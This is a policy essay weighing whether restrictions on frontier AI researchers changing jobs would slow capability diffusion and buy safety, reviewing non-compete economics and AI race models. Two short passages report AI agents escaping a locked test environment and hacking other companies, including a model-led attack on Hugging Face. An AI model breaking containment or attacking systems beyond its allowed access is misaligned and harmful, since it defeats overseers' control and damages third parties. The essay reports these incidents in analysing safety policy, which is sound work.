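*Researchers sit idle.* The number of researchers idle at any time is the number who leave their jobs each year multiplied by the length of the waiting period in years. If 200 researchers a year left the frontier labs and each sat out 12 months, 200 would be idle at any time. Someone who wants AI development to slow down everywhere might count that as a benefit in addition to the slower spread of secrets. But the 200 would include safety researchers unless the rule exempted them, and the labs could hire others to do some of the missing capabilities work.

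*AI systems may do more of the research.* Axios reports that many people in the industry expect models to start improving on their own soon. If AI systems helped rivals find methods independently, r would rise and hiring would matter less. In the 50 per cent case, one year of leave delays the rival by 3.1 months, and doubling r cuts that to 1.3. But each month might also bring more progress. If the index rose twice as fast as it does now, it would gain about 3 points in 1.3 months, not much less than it gains in 3.1 months today. The rival would be nearly as far behind in capability, but the labs would have less calendar time for tests that need people, such as outside review.

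## What non-competes have been found to do

Economists have measured how non-competes affect inventors and firms, but not inside frontier labs. Their results bear on two quantities that had to be assumed in the delay model: how often a restraint keeps people from moving, and how much less knowledge reaches other firms when it does. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, where state courts and legislatures have repeatedly changed how easily an employer can enforce a non-compete.

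### Movement and invention

Comparing firms that use non-competes with firms that don't is unreliable, because firms with valuable ideas have more reason to use the clause and may be more inventive regardless. Many economists instead compare states. They check whether patents and job moves fall in a state that makes non-competes easier to enforce, relative to states that don't change their law.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used yearly scores for each state's non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. The scores cover seven questions, including which business interests an employer may protect and whether a judge may rewrite an overly broad clause. Another question is whether merely keeping a job is adequate compensation for signing a non-compete after the job began. Virginia's score on this question fell from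 8 out of 10 to 3 after a judge held in 2002 that it is not.

State law changed 73 times in this period, and about nine in ten of them were court rulings. This makes the comparison more reliable, because a judge settling one employer's dispute is less likely than a legislature to be reacting to the state's economy. Johnson and colleagues followed 15 states from four years before a change to ten years after it, and compared them with 11 states whose law stayed the same. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, the number of patents, weighted by citations, fell by 16 to 18 per cent. The decline began soon after the change and deepened over the ten years.

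Most of the decline in patents looks like a real loss of invention. Firms might instead have kept more inventions secret, since staff could no longer take them to a rival so easily, but Johnson and colleagues found evidence against this as the main explanation. Patents also fell sharply for drugs and medical devices, where firms patent almost everything because rivals can copy the product, though this estimate has a wider margin of error. They also found almost no change in how often public companies told investors that they relied on trade secrets.

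Public companies increased their research and development (R&D) spending by about 10 per cent after the law became stricter, but their patents fell by 27 per cent. A company that expects its staff to stay has more reason to pay for research, but it also learns less from people who used to work elsewhere, and in this sample the second effect was much larger.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, independently reached a similar result. They examined 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016 and found that patents fell by 13 per cent after an average-sized increase in enforceability. They also studied Ohio, whose supreme court suddenly widened the use of non-competes in March 2004. Patents and inventors' moves within the state both fell relative to a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Ohio before the ruling.

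In a later summary for the website ProMarket, Reinmuth and Rockall put the fall in patents at 14 per cent after five years. The fall was 32 per cent in young fields, which include much of modern software, and about 13 per cent in older ones. If AI research resembles other young fields, the average figures understate the effect on it.

An older study, of Michigan, comes closer to what a restraint in California would involve, because Michigan went from banning non-competes to allowing them when its legislature accidentally repealed the ban. Most of the other changes made an existing restraint somewhat easier to enforce. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), as described by Reinmuth and Rockall, found that inventors in Michigan changed jobs less often after the repeal, especially those whose skills were specific to one firm. But this is one state, and a later study found that more inventors left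 Michigan after the repeal, so some of them avoided the clauses by moving away.

### How far movement falls

Stricter enforcement reduces movement in all the studies, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. Johnson and colleagues estimate that an average increase in enforceability reduces inventors' moves by 3.5 per cent. In 2024, Reinmuth and Rockall put the reduction at 22 per cent. In their later summary, they put it at 31 per cent after five years, and at 64 per cent for inventors at firms backed by venture capital.

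Part of the gap may come from how economists detect a move. They infer one when an inventor's next patent names a different company. If inventors patent less, fewer of their moves are recorded, and mobility seems to fall even if people change jobs as often as before. Johnson and colleagues corrected for this by simulating inventors with a constant 8 per cent chance of moving each year. They measured how much recorded moves fell in the simulation and subtracted that from the fall in the real data.

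The coefficients imply a fall of about 11 per cent before the correction and 3.5 per cent after it, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent decline came from missing patents. The corrected estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. However, Census Bureau records of job changes, which don't depend on patents, gave almost the same figure for workers in innovative industries.

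The smaller estimate, a 3.5 per cent fall in job moves, may be too small to explain a 16 to 18 per cent fall in patents. Johnson and colleagues found that patents fell most in the technologies where moves fell most, roughly one for one. At that ratio, the fall in moves would explain only about a fifth of the fall in patents. A few moves might matter far more than the rest, or the stricter law might discourage invention in other ways. Johnson and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. Reinmuth and Rockall's larger estimates leave much less to explain.

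Patent citations offer a more direct test of whether knowledge stops spreading. If it does, patents that build on other firms' work should fall most. In Johnson and colleagues' data, patents that cite another American company fell by about 12 per cent after an average legal change, while patents that do not fell by about 4 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant over ten years and is only weakly significant over the first five. Reinmuth and Rockall also found that companies began to cite their own patents more and other companies' patents less.

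The two teams also differ on start-ups. Johnson and colleagues found 3 per cent fewer new business premises in innovative industries and 7 per cent fewer jobs created at them. Reinmuth and Rockall found no clear fall in the number of new firms, so they attribute most of the decline in invention to established firms whose inventors moved less.

### A direct test of leakage

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, ran an experiment that let them observe whether a departing worker handed over a secret, which patent records cannot show. In 2023 they worked with two competing investment firms, Firm A and Firm B, and sent job offers from Firm A to about 14,000 freelance recruiters. The task was to pick out promising candidates from eight résumés, for at most one hour's pay.

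Every contract contained an NDA. The researchers randomly assigned whether it also contained a non-compete and, if so, whether the clause appeared on page seven or on the first page with its own signature line. The clause barred recruiters from working for competitors anywhere in the United States for six months. About four weeks after the recruiters finished, Firm B invited them to help fill a similar vacancy. About four weeks later, Firm A reminded them what they had signed.

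Before the reminder, the non-compete had no detectable effect on how many recruiters worked for Firm B. Afterwards, recruiters whose offer had the clause on the first page were 36 per cent less likely to work for Firm B than those offered no non-compete, and those whose offer had it on page seven were 52 per cent less likely. The abstract describes these figures as increases from removing a non-compete, but measured that way they would be about 56 and 108 per cent. The effect was much the same in states that do not enforce the clauses. Firm A had agreed never to sue, so the reminder alone kept many recruiters from working for Firm B.

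To measure leakage, the researchers made small changes to the wording of Firm A's résumés before the recruiters received them. If an altered copy reached Firm B, they knew the recruiter had passed on Firm A's confidential material rather than found the same candidate independently. About 4 per cent of the recruiters who finished Firm A's task leaked its material. Those who had signed a non-compete were no less likely to do so than those who had signed only the NDA.

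Cowgill and colleagues conclude that they can rule out even small effects on leakage. That is true in percentage points, but leakage was rare to begin with. Before the reminder, about 3 per cent of recruiters without a non-compete shared a résumé. Given the standard errors, the first-page clause could have cut this by 1.5 points, or half. After the reminder, when the non-compete was keeping people from moving, only about 1 per cent of the comparison group leaked anything, so there was hardly any leakage for the clause to prevent.

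Even so, the specialists who forecast the outcome had expected much more sharing, and had expected non-competes to reduce it. The result is consistent, though, with the earlier OECD finding on contracts that pair a non-compete with an NDA.

The job was very different from frontier research. After an hour with eight résumés, a recruiter knew almost nothing about Firm A beyond what was in the file. Market Business News contrasts this with a senior engineer who spends years developing a product. Such an engineer can help a rival without sending it any documents, and the altered résumés could not have revealed that kind of help. Cowgill and colleagues accept that their result applies best to résumés and client lists, and less to other trade secrets.

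The stakes also differed from those in AI research. Firm B paid $27 or $62 an hour, and a résumé from Firm A saved the recruiter a little searching. A good algorithmic secret might save a rival lab months of work, and the lab could pay accordingly. But a senior researcher has a reputation to lose, and her lab's lawyers watch where she goes, so she may be more careful than a freelancer about obvious disclosures.

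For AI, the result on movement may be more useful than the result on leakage. Cowgill and colleagues object to non-competes because they hold back all of a worker's skill and knowledge along with any secrets, but a policy to slow the spread of tacit knowledge would need that effect.

In the experiment, 15 per cent fewer recruiters signed the contract when the clause was on the first page instead of page seven, and the drop was largest among those who usually charged more. The recruiters who did sign with the clause on the first page were also more willing to work for Firm B after the reminder, perhaps because they had never expected Firm A to enforce it. A lab that adopted non-competes by itself and was open about its terms might therefore lose some of its best candidates and restrain the rest less than it hoped.

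Many recruiters missed the non-compete when it was on page seven of the contract, despite working in hiring. Half of those who opened the contract spent less than three seconds on that page. Star researchers with lawyers would presumably read more carefully, but the engineers who work under them might not.

### The case for enforcing non-competes

Defenders of non-competes argue that they protect an employer's investment in its staff. An employer that trains someone and shows her its research risks her taking what she learned to a competitor. Without an enforceable contract, it has little reason to rely on her promise to stay. It may therefore hire fewer people, teach them only what is useful inside the firm, or split projects so that nobody sees the whole. Each of these responses leaves less knowledge to spread.

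On this view, a non-compete need not stop a valuable move, because the new employer can pay the old one to waive it, much as a football club pays a transfer fee. The payment covers some of the cost of training. But the move doesn't happen if the two firms can't agree on a price, because they are fierce rivals or because the value of what the person knows is hard to judge.

Johnson and colleagues cite the legal scholars Barnett and Sichelman for the argument that enforceable non-competes help innovation. Barnett and Sichelman had also questioned the evidence on the other side, and Johnson and colleagues designed their study partly to meet those objections. For example, earlier researchers had often relied on a handful of legal changes, so Johnson and colleagues started from a record of every change over 24 years.

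They also tested whether stricter law merely pushes invention into other states, in which case national patenting in a given technology should not fall. But patenting fell behind nationally in technologies whose inventors clustered in states with stricter law. Their estimates imply that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, patents in a typical technology would fall by 23 per cent, a larger drop than within a single state.

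Companies did invest more in R&D when they could hold on to their staff, as defenders of non-competes argue. But the extra spending did not produce more patents, which is evidence against the defenders' claim that it leads to more innovation. Even the argument about investment looks weak for frontier AI, since most of the leading American labs invested enormous sums in California, where they could not enforce non-competes.

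The best-known argument against non-competes is also about California. In the 1970s the American electronics industry had two main centres, Silicon Valley and the area around Route 128 near Boston, but Silicon Valley then pulled ahead. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian credited its open culture, in which engineers changed jobs often and shared what they knew. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson added a legal explanation: ideas moved faster in California because it refused to enforce non-competes, while Massachusetts enforced them.

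Sceptics doubt that the law made so much difference. California's ban had more exceptions at the time than people now remember, and employers could keep staff by other means, such as trade secret lawsuits or pay that depended on staying. Observers of Route 128 in its best years described frequent job changes and many new firms there too. The Boston companies specialised in minicomputers, and losing that market to the personal computer could alone explain the decline. The Boston area later recovered, notably in the life sciences.

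These doubts seem fair. Nobody can isolate the effect of one legal rule by comparing only two regions that differ in many ways. But the newer evidence does not depend on that comparison. Johnson and colleagues left California out of their main sample because its patents were growing too fast for any other state to serve as a match.

Economists have also used theory to look for the best rule. Liyan Shi's *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (2023) is among the models that favour bans on efficiency grounds, according to Cowgill and colleagues. But Shi also found that companies with more of their executives under non-competes spend more on intangible assets such as research, as Johnson and colleagues report. The drawback is that non-competes can keep people out of the jobs where they would be most productive.

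Mueller (2022) found that inventors whom a non-compete pushed into another industry became 30 per cent less productive, while those who changed industry freely became 16 per cent more productive. An AI researcher barred from joining a rival lab for a year might likewise spend it on work that makes poor use of her skills.

A model built to maximise economic output leaves out the harm that a technology might do as it spreads, so the rule that is optimal in the model may not be the best one for frontier AI. If faster diffusion made a catastrophe more likely, a stricter rule could be worth the lost output. Judging whether it is would require an estimate of that harm, and no study in this literature provides one.

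### When the cost becomes the aim

An economist assessing a non-compete counts the extra research spending as a benefit, and the slower spread of ideas and the people kept out of the jobs that suit them best as losses. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI would also count the wasted talent as a loss, but would see the slower spread as a benefit and the extra spending by leading labs as a harm.

Read this way, the studies by Johnson and colleagues and by Reinmuth and Rockall are the best evidence that restricting job moves would work. They show that tighter restraints reduce movement, and they give some evidence that less knowledge then passes between firms. Supporters of the proposal cannot easily rely on this evidence and dismiss the studies' other findings, and opponents who cite the lost patents as proof of harm cannot easily claim that a restraint would have no effect on the spread of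 capabilities.

The evidence that non-competes slow a whole field is stronger than the evidence that they would lengthen one lab's lead. When non-compete law became stricter, established companies invented less, including large public companies with secrets to protect. They kept more of their own employees but could hire fewer from other companies. A leading lab would be in the same position. Its lead should still grow if it has much more to teach its rivals than to learn from them. But the top labs are often only weeks apart and recruit from one another, so restricting all of them might not change the gaps between them much.

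More R&D spending could also work against the policy. A lab that felt safer investing because its researchers could not leave might buy more chips and train larger models. In the state data, the fall in invention outweighed the rise in spending. Spending could matter more in AI, because computing power improves models even when new ideas are scarce.

The larger problem is that these studies show a general slowdown, with no sign that the most useful work is spared. The number of heavily cited patents fell about as much as the number of ordinary ones, and Reinmuth and Rockall found that the number of the most original patents fell more, by 21 per cent. Safety research is also young and original. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users can spread through a new hire, just as a method for training the model more cheaply can.

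If a restraint slowed all research at the frontier labs by a tenth, capabilities and the labs' own safety work would both advance more slowly, and each new model would arrive with about as much safety research behind it as before. The gain would have to come from people outside the labs, such as legislators, academic researchers and independent testers, who would have more time to prepare for each model. That gain is smaller if much of the important safety work happens inside the labs. A rule that exempted safety researchers would do better, if they could be identified.

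### From whole states to a few labs

The effects found in these studies probably run in the same direction at frontier labs, but they are much less likely to be the same size. It would be odd if researchers carried knowledge between drug companies and between software firms but not between AI labs.

One reason is that frontier labs protect their best methods mainly by keeping them secret, so a count of patents would miss most of them. Reinmuth and Rockall argue that patents still serve as a guide, because firms produce unpatented knowledge alongside them, including research methods and lessons from failure. This knowledge is close to what an AI researcher takes to a new job. But the tests on secrets themselves are limited. Johnson and colleagues could see only whether a company mentioned trade secrets in its annual report, not how many it had or whether they leaked.

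The legal changes were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change in Johnson and colleagues' main sample was 0.08. Moving from California's ban to ordinary enforcement would be a far larger change, and nobody knows whether the effects grow in proportion. If they did, a change five times the average would cut patents in a typical technology by about 64 per cent, which is hard to believe. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their claim to the levels of enforcement that American states have now.

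An average over thousands of inventors can hide wide variation. When Johnson and colleagues looked at each of their 15 states separately, patents fell in ten, barely changed in three and rose in two. Results from five or six labs would be even less reliable, because much would depend on whether the few people who understood a particular method were among those who wanted to leave.

The effect on patents built up over five to ten years, as each missing idea prevented others that would have built on it. Some of that slowdown would come too late to matter to frontier labs, whose leads last only weeks or months. Labs would sooner feel the loss of knowledge that new hires bring with them, but these studies do not measure that loss separately.

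Finally, a change in state law affects every employer in the state, while a rule for frontier labs might cover a few thousand people. Drug companies and ordinary software firms could still hire freely, so the wider economy would lose much less than these estimates suggest. A compulsory cooling-off period could also be stricter for the people it covered, since their employers could not waive it. The closest match in the evidence may be the venture-backed firms, where inventors' moves fell by 64 per cent, but those employers could still waive their non-competes when it suited them.

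## Whether a longer lead makes development safer

Keeping rivals a few months further behind is worth the cost only if the extra months make AI development safer. Supporters of a restraint reason in three steps:

1. When knowledge leaks from the leading lab, its lead gets shorter.
2. A lab with a short lead has to hurry.
3. A lab in a hurry does less safety work.

The conclusion that fewer leaks mean more safety depends on the assumption that a lab with a longer lead will use it to be careful. The steps in the argument only describe what happens when a lead is short.

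Many people inside the labs accept the second step. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 staff appeal to the US government. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

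A close race does not rule out a pause, however. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI paused despite having close rivals, but only after the break-ins. The safety work that supporters have in mind is the kind that would have prevented them.

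### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimates that better algorithms roughly triple what labs get from the same computing power each year. These gains would multiply in the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and he argues that keeping them secret could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power to American labs. By comparison, he thinks US export controls on Nvidia chips raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold.

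He expects the danger to be greatest when AI systems begin to improve their successors very quickly. A lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave it in a "breakneck international arms race" with no margin. With a longer lead, the country might spend six more months on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It might also build defences against new weapons, or give people time to think before they decide.

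Aschenbrenner believes that labs can keep these secrets. When he wrote, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he guesses that only dozens need to know how to implement any given breakthrough. A lab could vet those people, separate their work from everyone else's and monitor them closely. He points to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation.

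He wants much more protection against foreign intelligence agencies, with the government's help. Researchers would work in secure rooms, hold security clearances, and face integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He does not define that last phrase, which could mean a ban on working for foreign labs, a long cooling-off period or a bar on resigning mid-project. These would restrict people to very different degrees.

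Critics reply that so much security would slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner accepts that a single lab might lose out if security slowed it by 10 per cent and its competitors did not slow down. But if every American lab slowed by the same amount, the country would still advance at 90 per cent of full speed and keep its lead, which he thinks far better than having everything stolen. The same reasoning is the best argument for making any restraint on job moves compulsory, since a lab that adopted one alone would find it harder to recruit.

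His concern, however, is China rather than rival American labs. He worries that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knows all the secrets, and he has heard from friends that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the secrets stay in America. The move may even increase the national lead, because a second American lab can now build on them. It also gives spies another lab to target and more people to approach, so on his view it still carries some risk. But his argument supports limiting moves to Chinese labs much better than it supports requiring garden leave for moves between American ones.

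The delay may also be too short. In the middle case of the delay model, where hiring accounts for half the spread, a year of leave set a rival back by 3.1 months, about half the six months that Aschenbrenner wants for alignment research. That would extend a lead of one or two months to four or five. At his rate of progress, 3.1 months of better algorithms are equivalent to about 1.3 times as much computing power, far less than 10 times. A year of leave would provide the full six months only if hiring accounted for about 80 per cent of the spread.

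Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that has now passed. He expected those labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of them on many tests. Leaks could explain the small gap, but Chinese labs could also have rediscovered the methods after American companies showed that they worked, as probably happened with reasoning models.

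His best example of secrecy working is Enrico Fermi's agreement in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, and his colleagues had no published figure to check his against. The German project turned to heavy water, which proved to be a decisive mistake. Withholding the measurements may have delayed a rival by years, and it didn't require keeping anyone from changing jobs.

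### Other proposals to hold researchers back

Another proposal would use American arms and export rules to control who may work on frontier models. If the government put these models on its list of controlled technologies, showing the technical details to a foreign employee could count as a deemed export and require a licence, which the government could then make conditional on a background check. The proposal would also give more visas to skilled Chinese workers. About 38,000 Chinese students a year graduate from American universities in science and technology subjects, while the law allows only about 8,400 skilled immigrants from China. The newcomers would work in neighbouring fields, and China would lose their talent.

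These rules are meant to put the United States far enough ahead that it could slow down unilaterally without being overtaken. But they would control access to technology, and an American citizen could still leave one American lab for another.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has considered a much stricter approach. Its plan, *AI 2040*, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In a supplement, the group considers confining all frontier research to secure data centres, where researchers would live and could neither leave nor send information out. It guesses that about 14 per cent of algorithmic progress would still leak, compared with about 47 per cent if researchers could come and go. In the latter case, it expects most of the leaks to come from people leaving.

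These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Still, they suggest how far a government would have to go to keep know-how from spreading through people, and garden leave falls far short of that. The AI Futures Project itself prefers publishing nearly all research to the sealed site.

Most other plans to slow AI do not mention job moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty against superintelligence that would cap the size of training runs and ban dangerous research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools only in general terms. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside the labs, co-ordination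 across the industry and global co-operation.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that researchers were obeying a ban on frontier research. He lists 28 measures, including interviews, lie detectors, monitoring software and sting operations in which a false recruiter invites someone to join a secret project. None of them restricts changing employers. That makes sense, because if a treaty stopped frontier research everywhere, a departing researcher would have no lawful project to speed up. Restricting job moves matters more to people who expect the race to continue.

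### A race in which the lead buys safety

The second and third steps of the argument are difficult to test directly, so researchers have built mathematical models of races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

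Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team then chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

The effect of a lead is clearest when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the top team is 0.3 ahead of the second. If the top team chose a safety level of 0.5, the second would cut its own to just under 0.2 and win, because it prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. The top team can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, so that the second team could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so doubling the lead doubles the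 chance of avoiding disaster until that maximum is reached.

The table applies the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
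| Five, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the top two are likely to be closer together. But an extra team can reduce the danger slightly if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. More information about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to.

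The model supports restricting job moves because they increase the risk of disaster in three ways. First, researchers who change labs spread methods, which makes the labs' capabilities more alike. If this narrowed the range of capabilities from 0–2 to 0–1, the chance of disaster for two bitter rivals that know each other's capabilities would rise from 42 to 67 per cent. Second, departing researchers found new labs, which adds teams. Third, they tell their new employers how far their old lab has got.

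The last of these effects is probably small, because labs release their models and outsiders score them within days. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and they recommend sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. If having former colleagues on both sides of a rivalry makes the labs less hostile, free movement would have a benefit apart from its effect on the lead.

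### When a wider gap prevents a deal

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, reaches a more complicated result. It models two states, a leader and a laggard, over many rounds. In each round, a state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a useful discovery, an accident that hurts both sides, or both. The first state to reach an unknown threshold gets an AI powerful enough to give it a lasting advantage.

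The leader and the laggard can avoid a race through a deal. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, a laggard one step behind refuses because its chance of winning is too good. When the laggard is three or more steps behind, the leader refuses because it sees too little threat to make a deal worthwhile. The deal works only at a gap of two steps, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect occurs when ordinary advances in AI are fairly valuable in themselves. If they are worth little,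 a laggard far enough behind gives up, and a longer lead is always good for safety. If they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents the race.

Frontier labs already earn billions from ordinary advances, so the case in which the laggard gives up seems the least realistic of the three. A restraint that widened the gap between two labs from one step to two could make a deal possible, but one that widened it from two steps to three could prevent one. Nobody knows how to count such steps in practice. The leading labs are so close together today that a restraint seems more likely to make a deal between them possible than to prevent one.

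In this model, restricting job moves also has a use even if the leader is not careful. The leader can trade knowledge for promises from the laggard only if the laggard cannot get that knowledge another way, such as by hiring the leader's researchers. Cash is often a weaker offer, because the laggard becomes less of a threat as the gap grows and can foresee that the leader will eventually stop paying.

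Stafford and Trager find that some deals survive even when one side cannot see what the other is researching, partly because large-scale cheating would involve hiring that others would notice. Such cheating is easier to notice when staff move freely, so restricting job moves could weaken these deals. Their model covers accidents and the decision whether to race, but not spending on safety, so we can't use it to judge whether a leader with more time would use it well.

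### How much the lead decides

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop both assumptions. They add a measure of how decisive the race is. At zero, the winner depends only on luck, and higher values make the more capable team more likely to win.

When luck matters a lot, no team cuts its precautions, because the small gain in its chance of winning isn't worth the risk of an accident. The race is then safe whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. Risk almost always rises as the race becomes more decisive. In a moderately decisive race, risk is highest when each team knows only its own capability. Public knowledge of every team's capability is more dangerous than this only when the race is highly decisive.

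The case for protecting a lead is therefore strongest if a small advantage will settle who wins. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects a few months' lead on superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. Recently, though, the best model on Epoch AI's index has typically kept first place for only about seven weeks, so knowing who leads in spring does little to predict who will lead in autumn. That could change quickly if AI systems take over most AI research, because the lab with the best automated researcher might then extend its lead. Someone who expects this has a reason to want restraints before it happens, while the evidence for them is still weak.

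Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the losing team also contributes to the risk. This fits frontier AI better, because a lab in third place can still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. In their model, each team suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness and so takes fewer precautions, just as a country has less reason to cut its emissions when the rest of the world shares the harm. They suggest giving the most capable teams better reasons to be careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A blanket restraint on job moves would block one way of sharing that knowledge.

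They warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs. The warning is fair because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness among real labs, and the conclusions depend on both.

### Whether the leader would use the time

The most serious problem for the argument is that a lab may use a longer lead to go faster. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it. Winning by a wide margin brings no extra reward, and the leader loses everything in a disaster. A real lab can use three spare months to train a larger model, sign up customers before its rivals arrive or raise more money. Public companies did spend more on research when non-competes became easier to enforce.

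Supporters can reply that a lead is necessary even if it isn't enough. A lab that wants to delay a release for more tests may feel unable to if a rival will launch a similar model next week, and a few more months of lead would change that. This argument is persuasive if the leading lab already wants to be careful. Otherwise, restricting job moves would mainly protect the lab's revenue and help concentrate power in its hands.

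Aschenbrenner writes that commercial interests win whenever a lab has to make a hard choice about security. If so, it's hard to see why the same managers would give up months of sales for alignment research. He proposes heavy government involvement, which could let officials insist that labs spend the time gained from a longer lead on safety, but a contract between a lab and its staff gives nobody that power.

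So the argument works best with a rule that makes the leading lab use its lead for safety work, such as completing certain tests before a release. But a government able to enforce that rule on every frontier lab could also give them all enough time for the work, however close together they were. Restricting job moves would then add much less. It would still help preserve a lead over labs the government can't regulate, the most important of which are in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

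### What sealed labs might do together

Secrecy could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. *A small observation about the AI arms race* imagines that the top labs stop publishing and prevent leaks, so that each develops insights the others lack. If they decide to co-operate when AGI is near, they can combine those insights all at once. At the most dangerous moment, they might then have a much stronger model than any of them could have built alone.

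To illustrate how large the jump might be, suppose that each of four labs has a secret method that halves the computing power it needs. If the savings multiply when the methods are combined, a joint project would need a sixteenth of the original amount, or an eighth of what each lab needs alone. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that eightfold gain equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress, and it would arrive as fast as the labs could test the combination. Had researchers moved freely, the same gains would have come gradually, and people outside the labs would have had time to respond.

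This is a drawback of near-perfect secrecy, but probably a small one for garden leave. Labs often make the same discoveries independently, so their secrets would overlap. Leave also only delays the spread of a method, so only the most recent insights would build up. Labs that joined forces would also stop racing each other, and in Armstrong's model, merging teams is usually one of the best ways to reduce the danger. A joint project could decide to use its new methods slowly, though a government or a board would have to enforce that decision.

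### Sharing models instead of guarding secrets

Some people who want to slow the race would have the leader share its research rather than protect its secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2040*, told the podcast hosts Rodriguez and Cox that he wants "total research transparency" in place of projects that keep their findings secret. A lab would have little reason to hurry towards a new algorithm if its rivals could read it the next day. Outside experts could also check whether a model was safe without relying on the company that built it.

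His group guesses that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under this plan. It accepts this leakage because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and because governments would control the data centres where large training runs happen. Without that control, anyone with enough chips could use the leaked methods. *AI 2040* assumes a deal between the United States and China, but in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* the group accepts that it may be better to begin with domestic rules.

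A more modest proposal, internal model transparency, would need no treaty. It would require a lab that starts using a new model internally to let researchers at other labs use it too. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for scientific research. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to speed up all its other work and overtake DeepMind in science. If DeepMind could use the same model, Anthropic's coding advantage would no longer help it win elsewhere. Each lab would have less reason to rush to automate AI research, and some might leave that expensive work to others.

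Rival safety teams could also examine unreleased models. One such model, from OpenAI, led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and researchers at another lab might have found the problem earlier.

The proposal has obvious weaknesses, several of which its author admits. Lagging labs would catch up, so AI as a whole might advance faster at first. A lab could offer its rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price for the real one. Coding models also earn so much money that labs would have reason enough to keep improving them. The rule would also let rivals begin distillation months before a public release. However, labs would share only the finished tool, not how they built it, so a government could in principle combine the rule with limits on job moves.

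In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity. Restricting job moves is meant to increase the lead. Sharing reduces the lead, but it may also reduce the enmity, because a lab that can use the winner's model loses less by coming second. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. If sharing halved both, safety would stay the same, but if it halved the lead and cut the enmity to a quarter, safety would double to 0.8.

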